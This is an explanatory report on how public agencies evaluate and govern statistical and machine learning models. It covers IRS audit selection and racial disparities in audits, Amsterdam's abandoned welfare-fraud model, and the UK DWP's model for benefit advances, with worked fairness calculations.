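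Another project used the text of company websites to find innovative firms too small for the official innovation survey. It produced a detailed map of innovative firms in the Netherlands, but results were mixed when others tried the method in Belgium and Sweden and on topics such as the drone industry. It is also hard to measure the error in the website-based estimates where no survey covers the small firms.

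For solar power, the office did replace a survey of about 300 panel suppliers and importers, using administrative registers and no machine learning. Owners do not have to register their panels, so the registers miss some. The office and its partners trained neural networks to find the missing panels in aerial photographs, with an accuracy of over 90%, but this was still a research project in 2021. If few roofs have panels, even that accuracy could leave a large error in the total.

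These cases are a poor guide to how often agencies refuse. A team that drops a prototype has little reason to write a paper about it, so the public record contains more successes than failures. The people who built a method usually also wrote its evaluation. The Canadian papers are more favourable to the model than some of their own tables, and only the trade press showed how strongly users disagreed. Agencies may also not state all their reasons. For example, the survey question about planting intentions remains in use despite the plan to replace it, but that does not show whether the machine learning method was inaccurate, too expensive or unfinished.

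### Who controls the data?

A survey costs money and takes time, but the agency decides what to ask and when. In *Updating the Paradigm of Official Statistics*, a paper from Statistics Netherlands, De Broe, Struijs and colleagues (2020) see it as a problem that agencies lose this control when they use administrative records or big data. Their example is the number of Google searches for job vacancies, which may follow the official unemployment series for years without measuring unemployment. If people search differently after a financial crisis, the search series breaks.

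The statistician Yves Tillé and colleagues have also warned agencies against depending on web sources. A company can redesign its website, change its product or close access to its data without having to notify the agency. None of the Canadian or Dutch projects above is known to have ended because an owner cut off access, so the warning is based more on the risk than on recorded losses of access. Provincial crop insurers are probably safer partners than a social media company because they are tied to government, though they also want something in return.

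The argument for replacing surveys despite the risk is that they are getting worse. Statistics Canada cites rising costs and falling response rates as reasons to look for other sources. As more people refuse to answer, random sampling loses part of its advantage over the new methods.

Most of the alternatives still need a good survey. Statistics Canada's nppCART method corrects for self-selection in data from volunteers, such as members of web panels, by comparing them with a separate random sample. The crop model also depends on the November survey. De Broe and colleagues therefore argue for combining old and new sources, which is more convincing than either replacing surveys altogether or refusing to use anything else.

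The agency can combine models and surveys by dropping a survey that a model can match and keeping the one that it cannot. The crop surveys are voluntary, and farmers may be more willing to answer the remaining survey if they receive fewer. In 2025 Seay was still urging farmers to take part in November, because a higher response rate would improve the estimates. If too few answered, the agency would lose both its final harvest figures and its best check on the model.

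## How do tax agencies decide whether a model may choose whom to audit?

A bad model at a tax agency can put someone who has done nothing wrong through an audit, as well as spoil a published figure. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs both risks because it uses the same audits, from its National Research Program, to estimate a national statistic and to train a formula that selects whom to audit next. The statistic is the tax gap, the difference between the tax that people and firms owe and the tax they pay voluntarily and on time. The IRS projected a gap of $688 billion for tax year 2021, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

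### Random audits and their two uses

The IRS draws its research sample by sorting individual tax returns into groups by income, self-employment and claimed tax credits, then picking returns at random within each group. Examiners check these returns almost line by line, whereas ordinary audits, called operational audits, look at a few suspicious items. The IRS knows each return's chance of selection, so it can weight the results as a survey agency would.

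The same results train the Discriminant Function, a scoring formula that dates from 1969. A return gets a high score if the formula expects an audit to change its tax substantially, and high-scoring returns are more likely to face an operational audit. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) explains that the IRS does not use operational audits to fit this formula or to estimate individual underreporting. A good reason to exclude them is that a model trained on them would have no evidence about groups the IRS had never audited. If the IRS had never audited beekeepers, for example, the model might never choose one, and nobody would discover that it was wrong about them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and random audits solve it.

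The remedy burdens honest people, because a research audit is a real audit. The German judges' one-way rule could not work here, because the audit that supplies the statistician's data is also the official's action.

Examiners also miss some underreporting. For 2014 to 2016, the IRS estimated individual underreporting at $278 billion a year, of which $145 billion was based on what its examiners found. The rest was a statistical adjustment for what they missed, and GAO criticised the IRS for not studying why they miss so much. In one IRS trial, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers and the research audit program's usual examiners separately reviewed returns with incomes above $30 million, and the two groups generally identified different problems. A model trained on research audits will miss the kinds of problems the usual examiners miss, just as an autocoder can repeat a bureau's coding habits.

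### Letting a model draw the sample

Research audits are expensive, and the IRS has cut them sharply.

| Tax year | Research audits, approximate | How the IRS chose them |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 | Random within groups |
| 2015 | 14,200 | Random within groups |
| 2018 | 4,000 | Random within groups |
| 2019 | 8,000 | Half by the old method, half with models |
| 2020 | 1,500 | With models, random part only |
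| 2021 | 4,000 | With models |

The pilot began with returns for tax year 2019. Models now score each return for its risk of error and for how much tax an audit might add, and the IRS uses the scores to draw two samples. For the first, of 1,500 returns, staff form subgroups based on how much a return could help train the models to detect new or rarely seen kinds of error. They then draw at random from every subgroup, so every return has some chance of selection. For the second, staff select 2,500 of the remaining returns, choosing those more likely to produce a large change in tax. The IRS hoped to learn more from each audit and therefore need fewer audits.

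### What a chosen sample loses

Staff can still weight the 1,500 random returns by their chances of selection. They cannot do this with returns that the IRS picks because they look lucrative, since many other returns had no chance of being picked. Suppose 100 of 1,000 taxpayers each hide $5,000 of tax, so the average is $500. If a model picks 50 returns and 40 of them belong to these people, the sample average is $4,000, and nobody could recover the true $500 from that sample alone.

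That leaves about a tenth as many randomly drawn returns as in 2015 to represent the whole country. Other things being equal, the margin of error would be about three times as wide (the square root of 14,200 / 1,500), though better subgroups may narrow it somewhat. Detailed figures are also less precise. The old sample held more than 2,500 returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to working people on low incomes, and the new one has held fewer than 500 a year. IRS officials told GAO that the smaller samples would make the tax gap estimate less certain. They hope to supplement the samples with operational audits, but the estimate would then depend on a second model to correct for how the IRS chose those returns.

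Henderson and colleagues, a team from Stanford, the IRS and two other universities, measured this trade-off in a simulation. They treated the research audits of 2006 to 2014 as the whole population and had different methods choose 600 returns a year. Because every return had already been audited, they could compare each method's estimate of the average adjustment with the true average.

| Method | Extra tax found | Bias of the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits that changed the tax by under $200 |
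|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predicted amounts plus some random returns | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Random, with higher chances for riskier returns | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

The team's own method, in the last row, groups returns by predicted risk and gives the riskier groups a higher chance of selection, while every return keeps a known chance. The estimate is then right on average, and the audits find more than three times as much tax as a random draw. But the estimate is less precise, because each low-risk return selected represents many others, so one unexpected result can change the total a lot. The 600 returns estimated the average only about as precisely as 216 random ones would have.

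When bias and chance error are combined, the mixture of high-scoring and random returns had the smallest typical error, about 10%, compared with 15% for a purely random sample and 25% for the team's own method. Henderson and colleagues still consider such estimates unacceptable for many public purposes, because nothing guarantees that the bias stays small. Hansen and the modellers had the same disagreement, and here the modellers' approach had the smaller error. The researchers could see the bias only because they knew the true average, which the IRS never does. The bias could also change whenever staff updated the model, and Congress might mistake the resulting shift in the estimate for a change in taxpayers' honesty.

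### A pilot that had already replaced the old method

For 2019, the IRS ran the old and new methods side by side with 4,000 returns each, a fair test much like Statistics Canada's last September crop survey. But it dropped the old method after that one year, although it did not expect complete audit results until late 2024. Officials told GAO that they had not finished the documentation because the new method was still a pilot.

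The IRS's documentation left out basic information. Draft papers described several possible model designs without recording which one the IRS had chosen. The final technical papers included an instruction to split the data before running the models, but no explanation of how to do it. The IRS had no schedule for updating the models and no written procedure for checking them after an update. An analyst could not have run the models independently from these papers, so the IRS did not meet UNECE's minimum, methods reproducibility.

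Officials also tracked the average change in tax and the no-change rate, which is the share of audits that leave the tax bill as it was, but they had no targets for either. GAO wanted them to state in advance what results would justify keeping the models, changing them or returning to the old method. The IRS agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations. While commenting on the draft report, it wrote down who was responsible for each step and added the models' variables and code to its technical papers. It also kept the ability to restore the old method, though it had no plans to do so.

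GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a tool that the IRS built to help choose research audits and that two other units now use to choose enforcement audits. The IRS listed these as one use because it considered their goals similar. GAO's objection seems right, because a research audit of a correct return is still worth doing if it teaches the agency something, while an enforcement audit of a correct return is a mistake.

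### Models that look for unusual returns

Other IRS models are unsupervised, meaning they learn from the returns themselves, without examples marked correct or incorrect. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, the IRS's watchdog, reviewed them in *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025). The models estimate each line of a return from the other lines and compare the estimate with what the taxpayer reported. If a designer claims $30,000 for a car and the rest of the return suggests $4,000, the difference adds to the return's risk score.

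The IRS trains these models on current returns so that they keep up with new behaviour, because audit results arrive too late for that. For tax year 2021, the first audits started in October 2022, and most were still open when the main individual model was last run in February 2023. The models therefore measure how unusual a return is, so they may flag honest returns and miss common forms of cheating.

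The IRS tested some of its models more thoroughly than others. One model suggests the three most promising issues on individual returns that the old formula has already selected, and the examiner may ignore its suggestions. The IRS compared this model with its staff in a controlled trial. The staff were a weak benchmark because they had been reaching different conclusions about the same returns. Using the model freed 14 people to do audits. For corporations with assets of $10 million to $250 million, the IRS tested a model on past audits but ran no randomised trial. It put the model into use in March 2021 and kept no specific data on how the resulting audits turned out. The IRS did not pilot its model for large partnerships. The first 82 partnerships that this model helped to select had average assets of more than $10 billion, and their audits were unfinished when the inspector reported.

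A fourth model would choose individual returns for audit. In its pilot, it brought in more tax per hour of examiners' time but also left more people with an audit that changed nothing. Both can happen when fewer audits find unpaid tax but those that do find more of it. If five of ten audits find $2,000 each, the total is $10,000. If three of ten find $5,000 each, the total is $15,000, but seven people instead of five have been audited for nothing. An accuracy score can't determine which outcome is better. At the time of the inspector's report, the IRS had not decided whether to use the model.

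The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration concluded that the IRS could not readily show whether its models improved on earlier methods, and recommended feeding audit results back into the models. The IRS agreed, provided it had the staff. The advice is sound, because a model should not keep flagging an issue when audits of it find nothing. But only random audits can show which taxpayers a model overlooks, and the IRS has been doing fewer of them.

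### Measuring a disparity the agency could not see

The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so it could not look up whether it audited racial groups at different rates. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), a Stanford-led team that included IRS and Treasury economists, studied this in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, using about 148 million returns for tax year 2014 and the 780,000 audits that followed. They calculated the probability that each person was Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood, then estimated the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers in two ways.

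The first is a weighted average. Someone with a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black one:

audit rate of Black taxpayers = sum of bᵢYᵢ / sum of bᵢ

Here bᵢ is the probability that person i is Black, and Yᵢ is 1 if the IRS audited that person and 0 otherwise. Weighting by bᵢ mixes the two groups. Take 100 people with a probability of 0.8 and 100 with a probability of 0.2, and suppose the IRS audits 10% of Black and 2% of non-Black taxpayers. The expected number of audits is 8.4 among the first 100 people and 3.6 among the second. The weighted averages are 7.4% for Black taxpayers and 4.6% for non-Black taxpayers, a gap of under three percentage points when the true gap is eight.

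The other estimate fits a straight line through audit rates and probabilities and extends it to probabilities of 0 and 1. In this example the line gives exactly eight points. It overstates the gap if a name or address is linked to audits for some other reason, such as low income. The true gap should lie between the two estimates if the errors run in these directions. The team matched 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, where people had stated their race, and found that the errors did run in these directions.

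The team found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, a gap of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points when the average audit rate was 0.54%. It found similar gaps in 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018. Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often, and the IRS audits claimants more than most people, but this explains only about a fifth of the gap. About 70% of the gap arose among EITC claimants, where Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited. Computers select most of these audits without data on race, so open discrimination is an unlikely cause.

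Black claimants' returns contained more underreporting on average, but this did not fully explain their higher audit rates. When the team used the random audits to compare people with similar amounts of unpaid tax, it still found higher audit rates for Black claimants at every level.

### The choice of target

Much of the explanation is that the IRS's main program for auditing EITC claimants searches for overclaimed refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax, rather than for unpaid tax in general. In an invented example, one claimant claims a child who lives mostly with the other parent and receives $3,000 too much in credit. Another hides business income, receives $2,000 too much in credit and avoids $9,000 of tax. Software that ranks people by overclaimed credits picks the first claimant, and software that ranks them by total dollars picks the second.

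Elzayn and colleagues tested both rankings on the random audits and found that Black claimants faced more audits than others when the target was overclaimed credits, and fewer when it was all unpaid tax. Among claimants, the people with the most unpaid tax tended to have hidden business income and were disproportionately non-Black, while returns filed by Black claimants more often broke the rules on who may claim a child. The choice of target doesn't fully explain the actual audit gap, which was larger than the difference in overclaiming would produce. The data that the IRS uses to judge who has custody of a child may predict less well for Black families, though the evidence for this is only suggestive.

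What a model is built to predict also affects which income groups are audited. The IRS's algorithm has historically predicted whether a return contains an error, according to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022). This kind of yes-or-no target gives a $300 error the same weight as a $30,000 one. In the simulation by Henderson and colleagues, the methods that found more unpaid tax also selected people with higher incomes.

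The IRS had reasons for its target. The share of EITC payments that were improper rose from 24% in 2020 to 32% in 2022, and staff can close an average EITC audit in five hours, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*. Staff conduct most of these audits by post. Looking for business income instead would make each audit more expensive. But Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* that an extra dollar spent on auditing the top tenth of earners yields more than $12, against $5 for people with below-median incomes. Audits also usually put more strain on poorer people, since in about two-thirds of EITC audits the IRS withholds the refund until the case is closed.

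Brown Watch's opinion piece *The IRS Finally Acknowledged that Racial Disparities in Taxpayer Audit Rates* reports that the IRS later acknowledged the disparity and promised to re-examine its causes, but argues that adjusting the algorithm would not be enough. GAO also made recommendations in 2024 on fairness in choosing which claims for refundable credits to audit. By December 2025 the IRS had carried out two of that report's 16 recommendations, the one on research audits and an earlier one on partnerships. Choosing between the two targets requires no new technology, only a decision about which unpaid tax matters most. A test for equal treatment of groups could have detected the disparity, but officials would still have had to make that decision.

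### Counting the models

An agency can hardly test all its models if it does not know which ones it has. The IRS reported ten uses of AI in August 2022, and its internal inventory listed 126 in June 2025, 77 of them still in development. But the IRS had started 42 of the 126 before June 2022, so the number of projects has roughly tripled, and the rest of the increase comes from staff finding and listing older ones.

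GAO found that over a quarter of the entries in the IRS's list of AI uses did not state how the project would benefit the agency. Some tools were missing, including several that help the IRS's criminal investigators gather online information to build cases. The list also omitted the AI that a contractor used to check taxpayers' identities, and officials said they had not known the contractor was using any. About 80% of the listed uses involved some contracting, but as of May 2025 the purchasing office had not reviewed its existing contracts for other AI uses.

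By then the IRS was losing the people who could have done this work. Between January and May 2025, the research group that helps build the models and produces the tax gap estimate lost 63 employees who had worked on AI full-time or part-time, about a tenth of its staff. The team overseeing AI lost more than three-quarters of its people and stopped its quality reviews of the inventory. With fewer auditors, the IRS also gets fewer audit results for retraining its models. One official said the IRS might never use a model for ranking returns because it might no longer have the staff to carry out the audits.

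In March 2025 the IRS suspended its central review of AI projects, and in February 2026 it restored an independent review for projects that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A month later it agreed to all eight of GAO's new recommendations, including that it develop a staffing plan and measure what each project achieves.

The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) had similar gaps without the same upheaval. The Australian National Audit Office called the ATO's arrangements for AI "partly effective" in a 2025 audit. The ATO had 43 models of its own in production in May 2024. Its rules required an ethics assessment of each, but in August 2024 it had not completed one for 74% of them. The auditors found no evidence of structured and regular monitoring, and no continuing performance checks on the 14 models introduced since July 2023. The ATO had done some evaluation of its models for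 checking work-related expenses and had looked at two possible biases. However, its regular reports on these models gave no baseline, so readers could not tell what difference the models had made.

The ATO agreed to all seven recommendations. It planned to finish an AI policy and guidance on risk by December 2025 and to monitor its models across the whole organisation by December 2026. In both countries the tax office had written sensible principles and started using models before it could check whether the models followed those principles. The Australian auditors examined how the ATO managed its models but did not test the models. They say they are still building the skills to do that, so their findings do not show how well the 43 models choose.

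### What should stay secret?

Statistical agencies publish their methods, but tax agencies hide part of theirs because dishonest taxpayers could adjust the lines of a return if they knew which ones raised its score. The IRS gave Elzayn and colleagues details of its selection rules on condition that they publish nothing that would help taxpayers avoid an audit. The inspector's report on the IRS models has whole paragraphs blacked out. Of the 126 uses in the inventory, 65 were either too sensitive to publish or research that the IRS did not have to report.

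Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find and correct. A person who does not know why the IRS chose them cannot point out that the reason was wrong, even if they have a legal right to reasons. Nobody outside the agency could have measured the racial gap without access to its records. The opinion piece in Brown Watch therefore called on the IRS to publish its audit algorithms. Publishing the scoring rules would go too far, because knowing the exact weight on each line would mostly help dishonest taxpayers.

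However, the IRS withholds much more than the case for secrecy justifies. It already says publicly that a program looks for overclaimed credits, and knowing this helps a cheat very little. Yet researchers needed only that fact and the random audits to show how the choice of target shifts audits between Black and non-Black taxpayers. Tax agencies could also publish no-change rates, results for different groups and comparisons with the previous method without revealing any scoring rule. Of the 61 uses in the IRS inventory that were fit for publication, only 25 appeared individually in the Treasury's public list in January 2026. Officials said that the Treasury or the staff responsible had asked to withhold some of the others.

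A tax agency should keep good internal records even when it keeps its rules secret from taxpayers. GAO complained that the IRS's own analysts could not have run the research models from the documents. Auditors and vetted researchers can examine confidential rules on the public's behalf, as GAO, the inspector and the Stanford team did, but they can check only what the agency has written down and kept.

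The IRS could publish exactly how it selects returns for random audits, because nobody can arrange their affairs to avoid being picked at random. These audits also show whether people have learned to get round the secret rules, since errors would then become more common among returns that the models score as low-risk. With 1,500 random returns a year, the IRS would notice such a change much later than it would have with 14,200.

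## Why did Amsterdam drop its welfare model when the UK kept its own?

Benefits offices also have to choose whom to check, and the people they check often need the money within days. Amsterdam built a model to pick which welfare applications to investigate. In a live pilot, it wrongly flagged some groups more often than others and was hardly better than staff at finding faulty applications, so the city dropped it. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) found uneven errors in a model that screens requests for benefit advances, but chose to retrain it and keep it running. The decisions differed partly because Amsterdam compared its model with its own caseworkers, while DWP compared its model with picking requests at random.

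### An explainable model with 15 inputs

Amsterdam had a bad example in nearby Rotterdam. An algorithm there had ranked welfare recipients on factors such as their clothing and fluency in Dutch, and had targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds, according to *The Limits of Ethical AI* by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

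Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the city's model, called Smart Check. Amsterdam spent hundreds of thousands of euros on the project, hired consultants, spoke to academics and consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised it. The city wanted the model to lead to fewer investigations, with a larger share of them ending in rejection, while avoiding bias against vulnerable groups and performing better than caseworkers.

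Caseworkers normally screen each application and pass the doubtful ones to investigators, who can ask for bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. Smart Check was to take over the first screening. It was an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, so staff can see how much each input contributed to a score. Its 15 inputs included data on address, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits, but not gender or nationality. If an application scored above 0.56, the city sent it for investigation. According to the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, its public register entry for the model, one employee then checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated and a third made the final decision.

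The city trained the model on past investigations, which caused two problems. The labels came from caseworkers' judgements, which the city admitted were open to interpretation. The mix of cases was also unrepresentative, since more than half were labelled "worth investigating", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

### The trial, the repair and the pilot

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Amsterdam measured fairness by the share of all applicants in each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. By this measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with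 a Western one. This happened even though nationality was not an input, presumably because other inputs are correlated with it.

Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers. The caseworkers had different biases, wrongly investigating women more often than men and, apparently, Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

The city tried to repair the model by reweighting its training data. Suppose the past cases include 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 40 and 60 were worth investigating. Staff can give each of the 40 a weight of 1.25 and each of the 60 a weight of 0.83, so that both groups count as 50. They swap the two weights for the applicants with nothing to investigate. The weighted cases then contain no link between nationality and the label for the model to learn. On the 2021–22 applications, reweighting made the two groups'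 shares of wrong flags almost equal. But the gap between parents and other applicants widened, and the city did not try to correct any bias other than nationality.

From June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports, the reweighted model screened all new applications. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Investigations increased, but the share that found something was almost the same as the caseworkers' rate.

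The 0.56 cut-off probably explains the extra investigations. A model trained on data where half the cases are worth investigating gives scores that are too high for a population where few are. If the true share were 7% and the training cases were otherwise typical, an application scoring 0.56 would have these odds of being worth investigating:

odds = (0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) = 0.096

That is a probability of about 9%. A higher cut-off would have fixed this, as Lighthouse Reports points out, but it might not have fixed the bias.

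The reversed bias is harder to interpret. Like the caseworkers' old bias, it was against women and Dutch applicants, so the model may have been no worse than the caseworkers would have been that summer. The city could not tell, because the model had entirely replaced their screening. Statistics Canada and the IRS, by contrast, ran their old and new methods side by side for a year. Chance may also explain some of the gap between groups. If 800 men and 800 women had applied and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the 2.2-point difference would have had a standard error of about 1.6 points.

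Amsterdam dropped the model under growing political pressure. Lighthouse Reports dates the decision to November 2023 in its account of the methods and to autumn 2024 in its main story, while the city's register lists September 2023 as the model's end date. The register entry still includes the claim that the model assesses applications better than staff do, but the pilot results did not support this.

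The city could not fully reproduce its own results either. When it reran parts of the analysis for the reporters, it could not recreate the original split between training and test data. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding would explain, though the conclusions were much the same. One of the most open projects of its kind therefore fell short of UNECE's minimum requirement that an office be able to rerun its own work. The city's openness was still valuable, because although privacy law kept it from handing over individual records, it ran the reporters' tests itself and gave them the totals.

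### Working through the first model's figures

Lighthouse Reports published detailed results for the first model as it was before reweighting. The first four rows below are its figures, and the last two are calculated from them. All are percentages.

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04 | 34.58 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68 | 13.70 |
| False positive rate: share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 43.88 | 25.86 |
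| False discovery rate: share of flags that were wrong | 33.33 | 39.60 |
| Base rate: share worth investigating | 59.7 | 47.0 |
| Share of cases worth investigating that the model found | 59.2 | 44.4 |

The base rate, meaning the share of applicants worth investigating, can be derived from the model's error rates. Out of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the model flagged about 530, and a third of those flags, 177, were wrong. Those 177 people were 43.88% of the applicants with nothing to investigate, so that group numbered about 403, and the other 597 applicants were worth investigating. The same calculation for 1,000 Dutch applicants gives 470 worth investigating.

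Lighthouse Reports does not name the dataset behind these figures. The gap in wrong flags is consistent with the 2021–22 trial, because 17.68 is 29% more than 13.70 and the trial's reported gap was 30%. The base rates look more like the training data, since caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The table is therefore useful for comparing definitions of fairness, but not for estimating how many Amsterdam applicants make mistakes.

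The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the fourth. A non-Dutch applicant with nothing to hide was much more likely to face a needless investigation. But once the model had flagged someone, the flag was more often right if the person was not Dutch. Both statements are true because one equation ties the quantities together:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × TPR

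Here p is the base rate, FPR the false positive rate, FDR the false discovery rate and TPR the true positive rate, which is the share of cases worth investigating that the model finds. The right-hand side is 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59 = 0.44 for non-Dutch applicants and 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44 = 0.26 for Dutch applicants. The first factor, which depends only on the group, was 1.67 times as large for non-Dutch applicants.

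### What the impossibility theorems prove

Alexandra Chouldechova published this equation in 2017 and used it to show that if two groups have different base rates and the model makes mistakes, the false positive rate, false discovery rate and true positive rate cannot all be the same for both groups. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result for risk scores in 2016.

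The theorems still allow an office to equalise two of the three measures. With Amsterdam's base rates, a model could have a false positive rate and a false discovery rate of one third in both groups, but it would then find 45% of the non-Dutch cases and 75% of the Dutch ones.

Reducing bias by one definition often increases it by another when staff adjust a model without making it more accurate. In Amsterdam, reweighting narrowed the gap in wrong flags but widened the gap in false discovery rates. Lighthouse Reports writes that this trade-off always occurs, which goes further than the theorems, because a more accurate model can shrink every gap at once. Suppose that a model found 80% of the cases in both groups and wrongly flagged 20% of the non-Dutch and 15% of the Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate. The gap in false positive rates would fall from 18 points to 5, in false discovery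 rates from 6 to 3 and in flagging rates from 18 to 10. About 8% of all applicants in each group would be wrongly flagged.

The theorems also take the base rates as given, but a welfare office gets them from its own past decisions. If caseworkers had wrongly labelled some non-Dutch applicants as worth investigating, the non-Dutch base rate would be too high and the model's flags would look more accurate than they were. According to the labels, the model correctly flagged about 354 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. If one in ten of those labels was wrong, the false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants would rise from 33% to 40%, the same as for Dutch ones. Only a careful second look at a sample of cases could show whether that happened.

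Mathematics can't settle which measure to use, because that depends on what an office cares about most. An office that cares most about protecting honest people should look at how many of them are wrongly flagged, as Amsterdam did, while one that cares most that a flag means the same for everyone should look at the false discovery rate, which is the share of flags that are wrong.

### The UK's model for advances

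Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for working-age people with low incomes. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can request a repayable advance of up to the full estimated amount. DWP used to check claimants' circumstances in person before paying an advance, and fraud grew quickly after it moved the requests online. In 2020 the National Audit Office, which audits government departments for parliament, reported about 100,000 suspected fraudulent requests in 18 months, worth roughly £100 million to £150 million.

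DWP has used a machine learning model as one of its controls since May 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). The model learns from the outcomes of past requests and scores each new one for fraud risk. If the score is above a threshold, DWP holds back the payment until a caseworker reviews the request. Caseworkers do not see the score or know that the model flagged the case. Their decision then becomes part of the data the model learns from.

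DWP estimates that the model saved £4.4 million in its first three financial years. Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, put the number of rejected requests at around 7,000 in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to a parliamentary spending committee. The saving works out at about £630 per rejection, and under £1.5 million a year from a scheme that paid out £0.8 billion in 2024–25. DWP cannot give the model's cost because it does not separate it from other spending on data analysis.

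It is also unclear how much fraud there is to find. DWP estimated fraud and error in advances at £0 to £60 million for 2024–25, with the upper end equal to 7.5% of the money paid. Schofield explained that the department has no programme of random checks to measure fraud in advances and infers it from wider statistics. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the department's fairness assessment, credits the model with helping to more than halve the problem. But the estimate had already fallen to between £20 million and £85 million in 2021–22, before the model's start date, and by then DWP was using a wider definition of fraud than in 2020. Most of the known fall therefore came from other controls.

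### What the random control group can show

DWP also sends caseworkers a random sample of the requests the model scored as low-risk. These cases reveal fraud the model misses, as random audits do for the IRS. They also keep caseworkers from assuming that every case they see is suspicious. Amsterdam's pilot had no comparable check, so on this point the UK's design was better.

The department combines these low-risk cases with a random sample of high-risk ones "in equal proportions" and uses the result to represent all requests. It found that fraud was 2.9 times as common among the model's referrals as in this combined sample. DWP must mean by "equal proportions" that it samples the same fraction of each group. If the sample were half low-risk and half high-risk, its fraud rate would be at least half the referrals' rate, even with no fraud among the low-risk requests, and the ratio could not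 exceed two.

A ratio of 2.9 is a real improvement on chance, but it doesn't measure how often a referral is mistaken, which a claimant would want to know. If 1% of all requests are fraudulent, 2.9% of referrals are, and about 97 of every 100 people referred have done nothing wrong. Even at 7.5%, the top of the department's range by value, about 78 of every 100 would be legitimate.

The same ratio shows how much of the fraud the model catches, if one also knows how many requests it refers:

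share of all fraud found = 2.9 × share of requests referred

A model that referred 2% of requests would find about 6% of the fraud. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, its December 2025 entry in the government's register of algorithms, withholds the scale of use on the ground that publishing it could help criminals, though a fraudster could hardly exploit such totals.

A control group also helps only if the office counts errors the same way in both groups. DWP runs another programme, Targeted Case Review, which uses simple rules to pick existing Universal Credit claims for checking. In 2024–25 it found errors in 20% of the claims it reviewed, while the department's annual random sample found errors in 24%. The lower rate doesn't show that the rules did worse than chance, because the random exercise counts any error above 10 pence, while the reviews look for larger ones. According to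 DWP's equality analysis, targeting finds about 12 percentage points more error.

### Which claimants the model referred

For 2024–25, DWP compared how often the model referred requests from different groups and how often caseworkers then rejected those requests, which DWP counts as correct referrals. A value of 2 means twice the rate in the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Rate of referral | Rate of correct referrals |
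|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Did not report one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model referred claimants aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and was right much less often when it did. The figure of 49 for people over 65 is based on only 0.1% of the data, since few people of that age can claim Universal Credit.

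Whether the UK model is fair to non-UK nationals depends on the measure. Its referrals of non-UK nationals were about as likely to be correct as its referrals of UK nationals, so it is fair by the false discovery rate. But because it referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, it also wrongly referred about 2.3 times as large a share of them. Amsterdam used this second measure, and the UK's gap on it was wider than the gaps that led Amsterdam to repair its first model. DWP adds that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so the fraudulent requests recorded for a group may not come from its members.

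The department called a result "good" when both rates were higher than in the comparison group or both were lower. By that rule it approved the figures for couples, though the model's referrals of couples were only a quarter as likely to be correct as its referrals of single claimants. If 25% of referrals of single claimants were correct, only about 6% of referrals of couples would be. Couples would then be slightly more likely than single claimants to be referred by mistake, even though they were referred less often overall.

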